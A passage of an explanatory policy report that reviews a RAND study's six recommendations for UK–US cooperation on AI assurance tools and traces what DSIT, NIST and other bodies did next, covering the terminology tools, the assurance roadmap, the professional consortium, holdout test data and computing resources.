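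Assessing a subset of the tools is a sensible way to limit the cost, but the recommendation gives no criteria for choosing them. The number of users and the harm a faulty tool could cause would be reasonable ones. If a few toolkits account for most use, as the research on industry suggests, a handful of good studies could cover many AI systems.

User feedback is easy to collect, but it mainly shows whether people find a tool convenient. At least some assessments would have to compare teams that use a tool with similar teams that do not. Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education, where the US government's What Works Clearinghouse reviews studies of teaching methods by a standard process. They acknowledge that software often changes during a trial, which makes experiments harder, but note that researchers in schools cope with changing policies and pupils who switch classes.

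Publishing pre-release tests would cost less than running new trials, although developers have a reason to select flattering results. Kaye and Dixon suggest that each tool should come with the results of any validation, a statement of who paid for that validation, and a list of settings where the tool should not be used. If software applied the four-fifths rule, a bank or a foreign employer could learn from such a label that the threshold comes from American hiring guidelines. Finding out whether the software makes hiring fairer would still require a trial.

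## What the report recommended and what governments did next

Gunashekar and colleagues recommended six actions, mainly for policymakers in the UK and the US. Apart from Action 4, on assessing tools, the actions concern how the two countries could share information, terms and resources. They present the actions as topics for discussion, not as a finished programme. They name organisations that might take part in each one, but give no costs and no timetable beyond phrases such as "in the short term", so it is hard to tell when a government has carried one out.

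### Tracking tools and sharing lessons (Actions 1 and 2)

Action 1 is to keep track of which tools exist. Gunashekar and colleagues want the UK to lead at first and to work with the OECD team that runs the Catalogue, partly to automate data collection. They also suggest involving universities and the three bodies behind the AI Standards Hub: the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. Much of this was already happening, since DSIT's Portfolio was a partner of the Catalogue before the study began.

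Action 2 is more ambitious because the two countries would also record what people have learned from using the tools, including the obstacles they met and what did not work. They would publish this in a bank of case studies, which DSIT and NIST might develop and update together. Small firms and charities would benefit most, because they have the fewest resources to spare on repeating other people's mistakes. Getting companies to describe failures would be difficult, because few of the organisations in the Portfolio have a reason to publicise a tool that disappointed them.

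The researchers also suggest that the two governments invite developers to build tools for specific problems. They cite the UK's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which was already under way, as a model. The competition awarded over £500,000 to four teams, which developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are public.

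In November 2024 the UK government said it was "seeking to develop" an AI Assurance Platform, a single place to find tools, services and guidance, much like the shared resource in Action 2. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the study of the British market that announced the plan, estimated that 524 firms, including consultancies, supplied AI assurance in the UK. They employed 12,572 people and added about £1.01 billion a year to the economy. RAND's list, which counts tools rather than firms, has about an eighth as many British entries. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The largest group was 225 AI developers, so many suppliers of assurance also make the technology that needs checking.

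The first new tool for the platform was to be AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire to help companies check how they manage AI. DSIT consulted on a draft until January 2025 and analysed 65 responses. Most respondents liked the idea, but some found the language too technical for small firms, and many wanted different versions for different kinds of organisation. In its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, DSIT acknowledged that the scope was too broad and said it would not publish the tool. It plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI.

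It is less clear what happened to the platform itself. DSIT's study, published on 6 November 2024, described it only as a plan, although Computer Weekly reported that it launched that day. DSIT did not mention the platform in its 2025 roadmap for the assurance market or its 2026 response on AI Management Essentials. Two of the platform's planned parts, the Introduction to AI assurance and the Portfolio, existed before the announcement. DSIT probably never built the rest in the form it described.

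### A common vocabulary (Action 3)

Action 3 is for people in the UK and the US to use the same terms consistently. Gunashekar and colleagues use the definitions of fairness in their four sets of principles to illustrate inconsistent terminology. The table summarises these definitions and shows what an auditor applying each one would ask about hiring software.

| Source | What the definition of fairness covers | A question it raises about hiring software |
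|---|---|---|
| UK government | Legal rights, unfair discrimination against individuals, and unfair market outcomes | Does the software break equality or employment law? |
| NIST | Equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | Does it put a group of applicants at a disadvantage? |
| European Commission | A just distribution of benefits and costs, freedom from unfair bias and stigma, and a way to challenge decisions | Can a rejected applicant contest the result? |
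| OECD | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including equality, social justice and labour rights | Does it respect workers' rights, and can a person intervene? |

Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of each for interview. An auditor also finds that it makes mistakes equally often for both sexes. This is good evidence against the kind of bias that concerns NIST, at least for sex. But the rejected applicants receive an automatic email with no reasons and no way to appeal. The software therefore does not meet the "procedural dimension" of the European definition, which requires that people can contest a decision and seek redress.

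The UK definition of fairness does not mention appeals either, because the UK covers them under a separate principle called contestability and redress. A British auditor could therefore record the same fault under a different heading than a European auditor would. The OECD definition could also reveal a violation of labour rights if the software marks down anyone who has belonged to a trade union, even if it selects men and women at equal rates. The OECD text is the least precise of the four because it includes "fairness" in its own list of values without explaining the word.

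These differences matter when a company sells its software abroad. If an American supplier truthfully reports that its product passed a fairness audit, a European buyer could wrongly assume that the audit covered appeals.

To deal with this, governments could agree on one definition, or each could keep its own and publish a guide to how the definitions correspond. Despite the title of Action 3, Gunashekar and colleagues lean towards the second approach in a footnote. They think it is important to agree on what trustworthy AI is, but less necessary to agree on how to achieve it. They suggest that translating between terms could be more valuable, if each side understands the other's approach.

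Translation is the more realistic aim, because many definitions are tied to national laws that no group of experts can change. With translation, countries' requirements would still differ, but the American supplier would know which extra check to carry out.

#### The EU–US list of terms

Gunashekar and colleagues advise the UK to build on a list of 65 AI terms that experts from the EU and the US had drawn up, or to join that work. The list's first edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, generally shows a European definition, an American definition and an agreed final version side by side. The experts did not aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out terms that legislators were still debating.

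The entry for "adversarial machine learning" shows how hard it can be to merge two definitions. The European source used the term for an input designed to fool a model, while the American source used it for the study of such attacks and how to resist them. The agreed version joined the two, so it described a field of research in one sentence and the attacks in the next.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* defines the term only as a field of research. That definition is clearer, but it no longer helps someone reading a European document that uses the term for an attack. The second edition gives a single definition for each term, without the side-by-side comparison. Because it promotes shared definitions rather than translating between existing ones, the first edition is the better model for what the RAND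 team describes in its footnote.

For the second edition, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24. This edition has separate entries for bias, harmful bias and discrimination, all relevant to the hiring example. The experts had received 34 contributions from a public call for comments. Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms. The experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus, but it is weak evidence because people may also have ignored terms that did not interest them.

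#### The UK's terminology tool

A plan in DSIT's November 2024 study closely resembles Action 3. The department was developing a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI, which would define the main terms used in the UK and elsewhere and explain how they relate. It had already started work with NIST and the NPL, and hoped the tool would eventually become a global reference. DSIT thought it unlikely that everyone would adopt standardised language in the near future, so it chose to translate between terms, as Action 3 does.

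In the department's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 43 per cent of firms said they had limited understanding of both the UK's and other countries' approaches to regulation. Interviews showed that terms also differed between British industries. People in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI", those working on self-driving vehicles more often used "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI", and financial firms preferred "AI risk management" to "AI assurance".

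DSIT does not appear to have published the tool, and left it out of the 2025 roadmap. NIST has its own glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, which it describes on its *Glossary* page as a beta spreadsheet, with a final version to follow. This glossary can help readers of American documents, but DSIT's tool was supposed to connect the British and American frameworks.

### International coalitions and compatible tools (Action 5)

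Action 5 is to continue working with international organisations and to promote interoperable tools. The RAND team lists the OECD, UNESCO, the United Nations, the G7 and the EU, among others, and notes that the UK and the US already take part in these forums to varying degrees. Both governments could therefore meet most of this recommendation by continuing to take part.

The report's most concrete example is an agreement between the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would develop "an interoperable programme of work and approach to safety research". The RAND team had finished its research by then but had not yet published the report, so the report cannot have led to the agreement.

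The institutes could also give only limited support to the tools on the RAND list. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, concentrates on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, and does not cover assurance across the whole supply chain. An employer unsure whether an American bias audit is valid in Britain would need help from someone else.

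#### The roadmap and the consortium

The roadmap deals with "third-party" assurance, in which an independent organisation checks a system for the company that builds or uses it. DSIT had promised to finish it by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. Customers could not easily judge the quality of the services on sale, so the department considered three ways to improve it:

- **Certify or register people** who have the right skills, as other professions do.
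- **Certify processes**, such as a particular method of auditing for bias.
- **Accredit firms** after checking that they are competent and impartial.

DSIT chose to start by certifying people because it judged that the technical standards needed for the other two options were too new or too few. Certifying a process could also give the false impression that experts agreed on the best method, and make it harder for firms to update their methods later. These are good reasons for waiting, but qualified auditors still need valid measurements. A professional certificate will not enable them to assess a chatbot's fairness, for example, if nobody knows how to score it.

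In June 2026 DSIT launched a consortium, initially for one year, to prepare for the new profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists six British organisations and two independent experts as founding members. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, which also includes BSI, the NPL and the national accreditation service, UKAS. The NPL is also setting up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop reliable ways of testing AI systems.

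The consortium has five areas of work: skills, ethics, access to information, data standards and international compatibility, and the growth of the profession. The work on data standards and international compatibility comes closest to Action 5. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the members will consider how the British approach fits with frameworks in the EU and the US, and recommend ways to make the UK's skills framework and professional standards compatible with those abroad. This work focuses on whether other countries will recognise a British auditor's qualifications, while the RAND team was more concerned with whether different countries could use the same tools. No American organisation is among the consortium's founding members.

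By September 2026 the main products were still unfinished. The trade association techUK described work on the code of ethics and the skills framework as "underway" in the programme for its event *One year on* (2026), and said that the sector still had no professional body to set and uphold standards.

International standards may produce practical results sooner. UKAS is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A foreign customer who knows the standard can understand such a certificate without learning British terminology. But the certificate covers only the company's management of AI and does not show that a particular AI product is fair or safe.

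### Data and computing power (Action 6)

Under Action 6, the UK and the US would share the resources that researchers need to develop tools. One of these is a holdout set, which is test data kept out of a model's training data. Without it, a good result may only show that the model has memorized the answers.

For example, researchers might publish 500 questions that reveal prejudice about nationality. If a developer later collects those questions from the web as training data, its next model may answer all 500 well but still be prejudiced in other conversations. Gunashekar and colleagues warn that unseen data is becoming harder to find because the largest models train on almost all public data. They are concerned with real-world data rather than synthetic data generated by an algorithm.

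One interviewee told the team that governments hold a lot of unique data that nobody is using. The report suggests making it available through a joint cloud service run by the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource, two programmes that provide researchers with computing power. It cites a project in which NASA and IBM released satellite data. This is a poor example to follow for testing, because developers can train on anything an agency publishes. Test data would soon stop being useful unless the governments kept it private and let researchers see only the results.

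One way to do this is to use a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment in which an auditor can test a system without exposing confidential material. The roadmap mentions a pilot by the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot was meant to give outsiders safer access to AI systems, but a similar arrangement could also protect the test questions.

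The other scarce resource is computing power. Testing a large model thoroughly can mean running it many thousands of times and repeating the tests for each new version. Developing a tool may also require researchers to train or modify their own models. Two of the RAND team's interviewees said these costs were pricing academics and non-profit organisations out of the work. Such researchers can provide independent checks, while the companies that have enough computing power often sell models themselves.

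Both national programmes existed before the report came out, so their later work is not evidence that governments followed Action 6. Action 6 added a proposal that the two countries share data and computing power. The report cited a British agreement with Canada on computing as a possible model.

British assurance policy has since focused on a different obstacle, auditors' limited access to companies' information. Auditors may want to see training data, the model's inner workings, or records of how the company monitors it. Free computing time would not give a university access to any of these. The consortium is therefore working out what information each type of audit requires.

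The UK government also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, more than twenty times what it awarded through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The fund is meant to support new assurance methods that deal with the risks of highly capable AI. DSIT planned to open it in spring 2026, but techUK's programme for late September still described it as about to take applications.

### Evidence of the report's influence

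The terminology tool is the most likely direct effect of the report. DSIT helped to commission the study and announced the tool six months after the study was published. The tool also matches Action 3, because DSIT chose NIST as a partner and preferred to translate between vocabularies rather than adopt a single one.

Despite the match, the idea may not have come from RAND. DSIT based its November 2024 study on an economic analysis, a survey, interviews and focus groups that it had commissioned from other organisations, and did not list the RAND report among its sources. DSIT may also have influenced the report, since departments often commission research on ideas they are already considering. Gunashekar and colleagues drew on the department's published plans, and noted that its forthcoming introduction to AI assurance might do part of what they proposed in Action 2.

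The influence of Kaye and Dixon's review for the World Privacy Forum is easier to trace, because DSIT cited it in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the department correctly reported that 38 per cent of the tools in the review mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic measures. In its 2025 roadmap, it suggested that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools "may utilise" such measures, which overstated a result that covered only 18 tools and included passing mentions.

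The RAND authors publicised their recommendations in a summary on the OECD website, but the summary does not show that any government adopted them.

In January 2025, two months after announcing the platform and the terminology tool, DSIT also divided the work of its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit among several teams. The unit had been the most obvious candidate to carry out the report's recommendations, as Gunashekar and colleagues had named it as a possible participant in five of the six actions. The minister Ian Murray confirmed the reorganisation in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The change may help explain why neither project appeared in the roadmap, although Murray did not make that connection.
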